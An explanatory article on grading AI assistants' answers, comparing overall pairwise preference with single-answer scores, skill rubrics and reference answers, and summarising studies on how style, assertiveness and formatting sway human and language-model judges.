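# Grading AI answers with rubrics and reference answers instead of overall pairwise preference

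## What an overall preference between two answers measures

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another, which a developer has adapted to answer questions and carry out requests. Many requests, such as those for a travel plan or an explanation of inflation, have no answer key, so researchers often show a person two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The person's choice is called a pairwise preference. It is holistic when it covers overall quality rather than a named criterion such as accuracy. Since 2023, researchers have often used a language model, called a judge, in place of the person.

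The alternatives grade each answer against a scale, a list of written criteria, or an answer already known to be right. They take more effort, and whether that effort is worthwhile depends on what an overall preference measures besides correctness. Several experiments from 2023 provide direct evidence on this.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing. The pretrained model can continue a document but often fails to follow a request, so developers train it further on example requests paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. Some then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes the model towards answers that people prefer. Instruction-tuning datasets had grown to millions of examples, but in spring 2023 several groups tried far smaller ones and relied heavily on pairwise preference to judge the results.

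### From votes to a ranking

The best-known collection of such preferences comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research organisation LMSYS opened in April 2023. A visitor types any question and receives two answers side by side, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can continue the conversation before voting. There are four buttons, which let the visitor choose either answer, declare a tie or reject both answers as bad. Only after the vote does the site reveal the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they chose votes over scores because it is hard to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard, and easier for them to choose the better of two answers. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people.

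The simplest summary of the votes is the win rate, the share of its comparisons that a model wins. It has an obvious weakness, which is that it depends on the opposition. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor one number, its coefficient $\xi$, and ties the chance of a win to the gap between two coefficients:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

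Suppose A wins 300 of 400 votes against B, and B wins 200 of 300 against C. A's odds against B are 3 to 1, so the gap between their coefficients is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. B's odds against C are 2 to 1, a gap of 0.69. With C fixed at 0, B's coefficient is 0.69 and A's is 1.79. The model predicts odds of 6 to 1 for A against C, an 86% chance of winning, even though no votes compared them directly. B's raw win rate is 43%. If the site had paired B with C ten times as often, with the same proportion of wins, B's win rate would have risen to 62% without any change in B, but the coefficients would not have changed.

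Real votes are never this consistent, so a program finds the coefficients that make the observed votes most probable. Leaderboards usually rescale these coefficients so that a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote. On that scale, A would lead B by 191 points and C by 311.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on why people voted as they did. If voters like bulleted lists, a model gains points by writing more of them, just as it would by getting more facts right. Lists are part of an answer's style, which includes any feature that can change while the content stays the same, such as length, formatting, tone and confidence. Correctness depends on the content, specifically whether the statements are true, the reasoning is sound and the answer does what the question asked.

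### Preferred, but no better informed

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from community forums such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. They also selected for style. For instance, they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or written in the first person, so that the rest would read like a helpful assistant's answers. Their approach was based on what they named the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and later tuning teaches it which format to use with people.

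Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts, choosing one answer as significantly better or neither. LIMA's answer won or tied in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Plain win rates would be lower because these figures include ties, and workers preferred GPT-4's answer in 57% of comparisons. Even so, the result was striking for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. The workers agreed with one another 82% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. That agreement shows that they shared a standard, but not what the standard was. The researchers reported no separate measure of how many of LIMA's claims were true.

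In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined both questions using one set of models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens (word pieces) of ChatGPT output gathered mostly from public sources. This was about 200 times as much text as LIMA's training set, but still far less than is used for pretraining. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the imitation model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

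Training the imitation models on the broad collection of ChatGPT conversations did not improve their scores on tests with fixed answers: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HumanEval (programming problems) and Natural Questions (short factual questions). On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20 to 15 and the 7-billion one from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31. The failure to move towards ChatGPT's score is a firmer finding than the drops, because the test gives credit for an exact match, which a correct but chatty answer can miss, and the researchers suspected a tension between conversational training and the benchmarks. When they trained the larger model on 6,000 synthetic questions of the same factual kind, it reached 27.

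What the imitations had learned was how ChatGPT writes. The researchers compared their answers with ChatGPT's on several surface features, and used a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt as a rough ceiling:

| Feature | LLaMA before tuning | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
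| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, by GPT-4's rating | 57% | 98% | 98% |

In one of their examples, the question is how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both are techniques for training a program by reward. ChatGPT and the imitation model each open with an overview, list the differences and finish with a summary. ChatGPT's explanation is mostly right. The imitation model's errors include the claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when the critic is what actor-critic methods add.

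Some of the raters' approval was deserved. The imitation models usually stayed on the request, while untuned LLaMA often wandered off it, and that is a real gain for users. The mistake was to conclude from the votes that the imitations matched ChatGPT. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends as the crowd's. FLASK, a skill-by-skill evaluation from the same year, found that open models trailed proprietary ones most in reasoning and knowledge.

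*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is a useful cross-check because it used different data and had GPT-4 score answers out of ten instead of choosing between them. Tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 3,000 conversations raised its score from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU result rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. With 77 times as much conversation data, MMLU rose to 47.1, but GPT-4's score rose only to 6.00. The two groups disagree about whether more conversations can improve a model's test results, but both found that overall ratings levelled off early and were then a poor measure of what a model knew, even when each answer was scored on its own.

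None of this refutes the superficial alignment hypothesis. Gudibande and colleagues also hold that pretraining supplies most of a model's capability, and they give this as one reason imitation falls short. Debate has since shifted to what the hypothesis claims. Critics pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more tuning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) states the hypothesis more precisely, as the claim that access to a pretrained model greatly shortens the program needed to reach a given score on many tasks. In its experiments, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some tasks, though getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes to gigabytes. These sizes measure how easily developers can adapt a model, and they do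 not make a high preference rate evidence of knowledge.

### Confident wording hides errors

The imitation models changed in many ways at once, so their success does not show which change won people over. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered an answer's overall score. One group of crowd workers marked the errors in 900 answers. A different group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. These workers saw two answers at a time but scored each one instead of choosing between them. Refusing a reasonable request was estimated to lower the score most, and much more than factual errors or misrepresenting what the request contained.

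For a second experiment they added a hidden instruction telling the models to write either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowd workers again looked for errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers checked a subset with care themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with a factual error were:

| Tone the researchers asked for | Crowd workers' count | Researchers' count |
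|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowd annotators reported the fewest errors in them. The annotators found less than a tenth as many errors as the researchers did in assertive answers, compared with more than half as many in cautious ones. The researchers acknowledge that their marks are not a neutral standard, but only a large bias could reverse an ordering this clear. Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores, at 0.68. This correlation doesn't show which causes which, since people may perceive a good answer as a confident one.

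Asking narrower questions helps, but a rater's general impression of an answer can still affect the responses. Hosking and colleagues found that workers who checked for specific errors before giving an overall score produced scores that followed those errors more closely. However, workers also marked answers that belonged to a different prompt as less factual, though being off topic did not make their facts any worse. Expertise does not remove the problem either. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians' preferences were a poor proxy for accuracy and harmlessness.

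### Why style and correctness are hard to separate

The cautious answers in that experiment did contain fewer mistakes. Hosking and colleagues noticed that they tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, which means the instruction about tone had also changed the content. Length is similarly hard to separate from content. An answer can be longer because it repeats itself or because it covers an exception that the shorter one missed, and a voter who prefers it may be responding to either. Confident wording is also partly content, since "probably" and "certainly" make different claims.

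One response is to estimate how much style affects votes and subtract that effect. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that Chatbot Arena's ranking changed after an adjustment for length and formatting, and described this as a first step towards separating style from substance. The method adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula so that the predicted chance of a win depends on both the gap between two models' coefficients and how much their answers differ in length, bold text, lists and so on. It estimates the weight of each difference from the votes. A model's coefficient then measures its appeal after accounting for those differences.

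Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this to 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena that works much like the American one. With all the measured features included, answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 11.0% higher odds of winning, and answers one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, the one with more bold text would win 52.6% of votes instead of 50%. Small effects like this can still change rankings because models differ consistently in how they format their answers, and the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

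It is unclear whether the adjusted ranking is better than the raw one. The researchers compared both with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests that involve no arena votes. Across the 38 models they could match, the Spearman correlation with the index was 0.717 for the raw ranking and 0.635 for the fully adjusted one (1 would mean an identical order). Adjusting for formatting alone made no detectable difference. These results fit two explanations. Voters may reward bold text for its own sake, in which case the adjustment removes a bias. Or stronger models may organise their answers better and cover more ground, in which case the adjustment removes some of what made them stronger. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that ordinary votes can't distinguish between these explanations, and that doing so requires an experiment that varies the presentation while holding the content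 fixed.

### Other formats for a verdict

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single measure, and suggest separating them. Pairwise comparison is one of three judging formats they name. The judge reads a question with two answers and picks one or declares a tie. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 with 10 models to 4,950 with 100.

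In single-answer scoring, the judge scores one answer at a time, so the number of judgments grows only in proportion to the number of models. But the judge may miss a small difference that would be obvious with the answers side by side, and scores are likely to change more than pairwise verdicts when a different model is the judge.

In reference-guided grading, the judge also sees a reference answer, which is assumed to be correct or excellent, and compares the submission with it. Zheng and colleagues used this method for mathematics problems. It can be combined with either of the other formats.

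Any of them can use a rubric, which is a written statement of what to assess and what earns each score. Each item that the judge scores separately is a criterion. A rubric directs the judge's attention to whatever its author put in it, including style. In some of their smaller experiments, Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT rate helpfulness on a six-point scale. The description of the top score called for "headings, bullet points, or numbered lists", but none of the six descriptions mentioned whether the answer was true.

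## Score one answer at a time

Single-answer scoring is the smallest change from pairwise preference, since it keeps the same judge and question and only removes the second answer. This could weaken the reward for style, because a confident tone stands out most beside an answer that lacks it. It could also hide small differences between answers, as Zheng and colleagues warned. Researchers have found both effects.

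### From prompt to score

A single-answer prompt contains the question, the answer, an instruction about what to assess, and a scale. Researchers use scales such as 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) told their judges to check an answer against each formatting instruction in turn, ignore its length, and score it from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). Their prompt did not describe the difference between a 3 and a 5, so each judge applied its own standard. Describing every score should help, but in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that judges favour scores at particular positions in the list of descriptions. Shuffling the list a few times reduced this error for most of the models they tested.

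The judge's reply is usually a single number, but the model has computed more than that. Before writing each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The usual method keeps the most likely score and discards the rest. The expected score is instead an average of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{7} s\,p(s)}{\sum_{s=1}^{7} p(s)}$$

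Here $p(s)$ is the probability of the token for score $s$. The denominator corrects for any probability that falls on tokens other than scores, such as a line break. Suppose a judge produces these probabilities for two answers:

| Score | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Answer B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |

The most likely score is 5 for both, so the usual method gives a tie. A's expected score is 4 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.50 + 6 × 0.30 + 7 × 0.10 = 5.40, and B's is 4.45. Some companies do not let users see their models' probabilities, but a grader can still estimate the expected score by asking for a score many times with random sampling on and averaging the replies.

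Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the expected value with the most likely one on pairs for which people had already chosen the better answer. Across several judging formats, the expected value was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored single answers from 1 to 9, switching to expected scores raised its accuracy on one dataset from 84% to 88%, counting a tie as half right. The most likely scores had tied on 17% of the pairs. The expected scores were 72% accurate on those pairs, so GPT-4o's probabilities helped distinguish answers that had the same most likely score.

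Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring can undo some of this gain. Once the judge has reached a conclusion in its explanation, it puts nearly all the probability on one score. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that a brief explanation cut the average spread of GPT-4o's scores by more than half, and that expected scores were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. Small judges lost much more accuracy than GPT-4o, which scored 88.0% without an explanation and 87.4% with one. A grader who wants to check the judge's reasons would therefore lose little accuracy with a judge as strong as GPT-4o.

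To rank models, a grader can average each model's scores over the same set of questions. Alternatively, the grader can convert the scores into comparisons, where the higher score on each question wins and equal scores tie. The Bradley–Terry method then ranks the models as it would from votes. This conversion discards the margin, so A's lead of 0.95 in the example counts the same as a lead of 0.05.

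### Changing only the style

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether style sways judges less when they score single answers than when they compare two. They used MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of 80 questions, with answers from six models. The judges were four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Each judge first evaluated a pair of answers both ways, scoring each answer on its own and comparing the two. For the comparisons, they showed each pair in both orders and combined the results, so that a judge's preference for the first or second position would not decide the verdict.

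OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote whichever answer the judge had ranked lower, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The researchers told it not to change facts or figures and not to correct mistakes. In one conversation, a user asks how many people boarded a bus at the terminal. The right answer is 38, but the model's answer is 15, and the assertive rewrite calls 15 "indisputable". The judge evaluated the pair again, and the researchers counted a flip if the rewritten answer now won. These are the flip rates, with single-answer scoring first and pairwise comparison second:

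| Judge | More assertive | Wordier | More flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 9.5% / 33.3% | 8.0% / 31.0% | 10.5% / 34.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 7.0% / 42.5% | 12.0% / 39.0% | 7.5% / 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 11.0% / 41.0% | 9.0% / 35.5% | 10.5% / 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 8.5% / 25.5% | 8.0% / 35.2% | 10.2% / 36.0% |

On average, about 35% of pairwise verdicts flipped, compared with about 9% of verdicts based on single scores. The gap appears for every judge and every style, and larger judges did not consistently flip less often than small ones. A flip means only that the judge reversed its own earlier verdict, and some of those earlier verdicts were presumably wrong, but a change of tone is still no reason to reverse a verdict about quality.

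The researchers also made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and recalculated the rankings. Those models climbed sharply in the pairwise ranking and moved less in the single-score ranking. But before this change, the single-score ranking had placed GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B among the bottom three of the six models. GPT-4 was easily the strongest of the six by most other measures, so the single-score ranking may have been inaccurate even though it was more stable.

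### Robust or blunt?

A judge that gave every answer a 5 would have a flip rate of zero. A flip requires the rewritten answer to overtake the other answer, so a method that often produces ties will have a low flip rate whether or not it measures quality well.

Tripathi and colleagues' second dataset has 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions that a program can check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. When two answers both followed all three instructions, the scores judges gave them individually tied in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. The same judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. The judges were told to assess only the formatting, so a tie was the right verdict, and single-answer scoring reached it far more often. But a scoring method too coarse to detect differences between answers would also produce ties here. The researchers used expected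 scores, which are decimals and would seldom match exactly, and they do not explain how they rounded them before counting scores as "identical".

Their experiment with unequal answers is a better test. GPT-4 wrote one answer that followed all three instructions and others that broke one, two or all three. The researchers then had only the worse answers rewritten to sound assertive, and measured how often the two largest judges still ranked the compliant answer higher. The judges' accuracy dropped sharply in direct comparison when the assertive answer broke one or two instructions, but barely changed when they scored each answer separately.

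Bluntness can't explain that result, because a judge that scored both answers the same would not have ranked the compliant one higher. But the result is narrow. A missing bullet point is easy to spot in an answer read alone, particularly when the prompt tells the judge to look for it, and the experiment did not include false claims in fluent explanations, which are harder to find.

Single scores can also miss real differences. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, a study from July 2026, had a judge score attempts to convert pictures of tables into structured text. When two attempts differed by more than 0.05 in their measured similarity to the correct table, on a scale from 0 to 1, the judge still gave them the same score in 42% of cases on one dataset and 24% on another. Single-answer scoring therefore seems to owe its low flip rate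 partly to resistance to style and partly to ties, but we can't tell from the flip rates alone how much each contributes.

### Polished answers to the wrong request

LLMBar, which Zeng and colleagues built to test judges, has 319 adversarial pairs in which the more polished answer is the wrong one. In 226 of them, the wrong answer responds to a similar but different request. One request is for "an example" that illustrates artificial intelligence. The first answer is a fluent survey of applications in medicine, finance and elsewhere, and the second describes a robot vacuum cleaner. People judged the second better because the request was for a single example. The survey contains no false statement, so this mainly tests whether an answer does what the question asked, rather than whether its facts are right.

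Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, ran five judges on these pairs in both formats, using expected scores on a five-point scale for the single answers. They also tried a hybrid that they named PRePair. In it, the judge analyses each answer alone, then sees both answers with both analyses and picks one. The figures are the share of pairs that each judge got right, and guessing would score 50%:

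| Judge | Direct comparison | Single-answer scoring | PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48.6% | 61.4% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 87.8% | 86.2% |

Every judge did better when it scored answers one at a time than when it compared them directly. GPT-3.5 did worse than chance when comparing answers, so the polish misled it, but it only reached chance when scoring them separately. For GPT-4o, the advantage was only two percentage points, or six of 319 pairs. The Llama result is less certain than the others because the paper reports its pairwise accuracy as 48.6% in one table and 61.4% in another.

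PRePair improved on ordinary pairwise comparison for all five judges, but it clearly beat single-answer scoring only for Llama, and slightly beat it for GPT-3.5. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts and found that 64 accurately described the weaknesses of the answer the judge chose. In those cases the judge had given the weaknesses too little weight. Analysing the answers separately helped weaker judges. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 54.2% when it analysed them separately and 37.6% when it wrote the same kind of analyses with both answers in view. For GPT-4o the separation made no difference.

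Direct comparison did better on ordinary pairs, where nobody had designed the worse answer to look good. Jeong and colleagues tested four of the judges on 358 such pairs, again with expected scores. GPT-3.5 was right 88.0% of the time when it compared the two answers directly and 75.7% when it scored them one at a time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 93.9% and 90.2%. The choice of format mattered much less for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5 on both kinds of pair.

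Better instructions can also make up the difference. *VERA* (2026), which trains small models as judges, lists published LLMBar results for GPT-4 as a pairwise judge. GPT-4's adversarial accuracy was 73.1% with a plain prompt and 82.8% when the prompt added general rules, criteria for the particular question and a reference answer. GPT-4 was about as accurate when it scored answers one at a time, although the two studies average the results differently. The polished answers remain a problem for small judges, since *VERA*'s own models with 8 and 14 billion parameters reached 65% and 70%.

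It is less clear how well Tripathi and colleagues' result carries over to stronger judges. They left out GPT models, partly because they needed access to the judges' probabilities. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that four of five still strongly favoured formatted text over plain prose with the same content. But Soumik's judges only compared answers and didn't score them one at a time, so we don't know whether the fourfold gap in flip rates would persist with newer judges.

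### Small differences and contradictory verdicts

A wider scale does not necessarily produce finer scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100 to pick the best of four answers to each of 5,000 questions. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and it gave two answers to the same question the same score about 67% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring answer achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one.

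Landesberg had GPT-5 compare answers directly in 7,000 pairs. This achieved 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21% with single scores, although 500 of the pairs were very easy because they included a deliberately bad answer. In the 3,662 pairs where the single scores had tied but the dataset's reference ratings differed, GPT-5 picked the higher-rated answer about 78% of the time. The ratings are only a proxy for quality, so some of this agreement could come from similar preferences about style. Direct comparison also lost its advantage in a stricter test with four answers per question and a full count of the tokens used. Some of the weakness of single scores comes from particular judges. On a separate sample of 500 questions, single scores from GPT-5.2 achieved 69% of the possible improvement, while those from four other models achieved between 19% and 48%.

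When two answers get the same score, comparing them directly may reveal a real difference or produce a spurious one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a case that looks more like the second. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini gave two sets of answers almost the same average score, with gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten that were not statistically significant. The same judges still picked winners when they compared the answers, and on many questions the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison. In Landesberg's test of tied pairs, accuracy was 94% where the reference ratings were far apart and 66% where they were close. A forced choice between tied answers is therefore less reliable when the answers are close in quality, which is also when ties are most likely.

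In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge's scores contradict its own comparisons. They counted a contradiction when the lower-scoring answer won or tied the comparison, or when the scores tied but the comparison had a winner. On a five-point scale, this happened in 23.3% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o. When they instead asked for a score on a 100-point scale, calculated the expected score and converted it back to five points, contradictions fell to 14.9% for Llama and 22.6% for GPT-4o. Coarse scores therefore caused a large share of Llama's contradictions but a smaller share of GPT-4o's.

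When a score contradicts a comparison, the score isn't necessarily wrong, because comparisons also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but then C to A. Wang, Song and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency, or one involving ties, in 24% of the sets of five answers that GPT-4o judged. How much the disagreement between scores and comparisons matters depends on how fine a ranking the grader needs. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to judge systems that look up documents before answering. Scores and comparisons agreed on which groups of systems were better, but not on the order within those groups.

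### Scales that drift

A judge that scores one answer at a time has to apply the same scale every time, whereas a pairwise judge only has to decide which answer is better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered study of essay scoring, found that judges that agreed equally well with human scores could differ by as much as 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Upgrading a judge to a newer version shifted its scores by up to 13% of the scale. A uniform shift doesn't change the ranking if one judge scores every answer, but it causes real problems when a grader applies a fixed pass mark or compares this month's scores with last year's.

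Asking the same judge repeatedly does not help, because the average converges on the same biased score. The study recommends keeping a fixed set of human-scored answers, called anchors, and having the judge rescore them at intervals. A check with 20 essays caught four of the five shifts, and 30 to 100 anchors were enough to remove most of the error that this method can correct.

This works only if all the scores shift together. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that a new judge can also rank the answers differently or fail to tell them apart. It recommends running the new judge on the anchors first. If the scores have only shifted up or down, the grader can adjust them. If the order has changed, the new judge needs to rescore the old answers. If the new judge no longer separates good answers from bad ones, the grader should not use its scores.

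Judges can also be harsher on some models than on others, and then no single adjustment will bring them into line. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, showed why adding questions doesn't solve this. Reliability here means the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences between models. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, it can rise no higher than

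$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between the models' average scores and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance in how a judge's severity changes from model to model. If $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is a quarter of $\sigma_s^2$, the ceiling is 0.8, a conventional minimum for reliable measurement. More questions average out the luck of which questions the grader picked, but the judge's leanings towards particular models stay the same.

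Anand used six current judges and a general 0-to-5 scale to estimate ceilings of 0.80 for MT-Bench and 0.83 to 0.93 for three other question sets. These ceilings measure agreement between judges, not correctness. In a smaller test of pairwise comparison, the ceiling was 0.99, though a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

The judges' prompt also affected the ceiling. Anand replaced the general prompt with MT-Bench's own, which has a 1-to-10 scale and supplies reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same eight judges and the same questions, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3. The wording, scale and reference answers all changed at once, so the test does not show how much each contributed.

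## Score separate skills with a fixed rubric

A judge that gives one score for overall quality has to weigh an answer's qualities against each other. Zheng and colleagues' prompt for this kind of scoring lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but gives no weights, so a detailed answer with one wrong figure could reasonably get a 4 or an 8 out of ten. A skill-specific rubric avoids this by covering a single ability, such as factuality, in words that the grader can reuse for any question that requires that ability.

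Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *FLASK*, worked this idea out in detail. They divided what a good answer requires into four abilities and twelve skills:

| Ability | Skills |
|---|---|
| Logical thinking | Robustness (no contradictions or missed cases), correctness (of the final answer), efficiency (no redundant steps) |
| Background knowledge | Factuality, commonsense understanding |
| Problem handling | Comprehension (doing what the request asked), insightfulness (originality), completeness (breadth and detail), metacognition (admitting uncertainty and limits) |
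| User alignment | Readability, conciseness, harmlessness |

Each skill has its own description of every score from 1 to 5. For logical correctness, a 5 means that the final answer is completely accurate, a 4 that it has minor errors which are easy to fix, and a 2 that it has errors which critically undermine it. Readability and conciseness are mostly matters of style, but logical correctness has almost nothing to do with style. Factuality covers more than accuracy, because the top score also requires reliable evidence or citations. An accurate answer without sources can therefore lose points, and invented citations could raise an answer's score if the judge doesn't check them.

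### From a question to its scores

Ye and colleagues collected 1,740 English questions from 122 existing datasets, each with a reference answer. They used GPT-4's answer where a dataset had none. GPT-4 then labelled every question with the three skills it most needed, its subject area (one of ten, such as history or coding) and its difficulty, from 1 for everyday knowledge to 5 for expert knowledge. The researchers had first set no limit on the number of skills, but GPT-4 labelled nearly every question with readability and comprehension. It also chose skills at certain positions in the list more often, so they shuffled the list for each question.

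Their labelling instructions use a problem about a skipping contest as an example of difficulty level 2 in mathematics. Sam skips 16 times in each of four rounds. Jeff makes one skip fewer than Sam in the first round, three fewer in the second, four more in the third and half as many in the fourth. The task is to find Jeff's average number of skips per round. He made 15, 13, 20 and 8, so the reference answer is 14.

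Suppose GPT-4 picks logical correctness, logical robustness and comprehension as the three skills. An assistant sets out the rounds in a neat list with a confident summary, but adds three in the second round instead of subtracting, and arrives at 15.5. The judge receives the question, the reference answer, the assistant's answer and the three rubrics. It comments on each skill before giving any scores, under instructions not to let its assessment of one skill affect another. Reasonable scores would be 2 for correctness, because the final answer is wrong; 3 for robustness, if the judge regards one slip in four steps as minor; and 5 for comprehension, because the answer addresses exactly what was asked.

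The neat list does not raise the scores, because readability is not one of the three skills. This is meant to reduce the reward for style, but it depends on the judge following the instruction to keep the skills apart. Each score goes into the assistant's average for that skill. The scores also count towards its results in mathematics and at difficulty level 2, but they are not combined into a total for the question.

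Human reviewers checked GPT-4's labels on 200 questions and accepted 95% of its skill choices and 81% of its subject labels. They saw GPT-4's choices before judging them, and accepting a plausible suggestion is easier than choosing the same three skills independently. The 95% acceptance rate therefore shows that the skill choices were defensible, but other choices might have been just as defensible.

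### Agreement with human raters

Ten students at KAIST, a South Korean university, scored the answers that GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and two open models, Vicuna and Alpaca, gave to the same 200 questions. Three students rated the answers to each question. They used the same rubrics as GPT-4 and also had the reference answer, but they saw all four models' answers at once, whereas GPT-4 scored one at a time. A person took more than four minutes and cost $1.30 per query, compared with about two seconds and $0.06 for GPT-4.

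Ye and colleagues then removed parts of the method one by one to see how far GPT-4's agreement with the students fell:

| What GPT-4 did | Spearman correlation with people |
|---|---|
| One overall score, with reference answer | 0.641 |
| Skill scores, full method | 0.680 |
| Skill scores without the rubric's score descriptions | 0.646 |
| Skill scores without an explanation first | 0.634 |
| Skill scores without the reference answer | 0.516 |

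Scoring skills separately improved the result by 0.039. Removing the reference answer lowered it by 0.164, about four times as much, and left the skill scores well behind a single overall score given with a reference answer. A grader with time for only one improvement should therefore write reference answers rather than skill rubrics, at least for questions like these. Skill scores were barely better than the overall score when the rubric didn't describe each of the five scores, so a rubric should include those descriptions as well as the name of the skill.

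The gain from scoring skills separately is probably real, because two weaker judges also improved, GPT-3.5 from 0.360 to 0.424 and Claude from 0.352 to 0.432. But the comparison put the overall score at a disadvantage, because the researchers copied it to each of the question's skills. If the students gave an answer 5 for readability and 2 for correctness, no single number could match both. Some of the 0.039 gain therefore comes from using several numbers instead of one. The gain also doesn't show that separate scores would pick the better of two answers more often.

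The reference answer's contribution also needs caution, because the students still had the reference answer when GPT-4 did not. If a reference answer was wrong, GPT-4 and the students could both make the same mistake when given it and still agree.

Explanations helped here, but Wang, Zhang and Choi later found a different result when they averaged over a judge's probabilities. Ye and colleagues used the score GPT-4 wrote down, so there was no spread of probabilities for an explanation to narrow.

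Agreement varied far more between skills than between versions of the method. The first column below is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The second is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line. They are different statistics, so the useful comparison is down each column:

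| Skill | Agreement among people | Correlation of people with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical correctness | 0.730 | 0.896 |
| Factuality | 0.424 | 0.747 |
| Comprehension | 0.296 | 0.575 |
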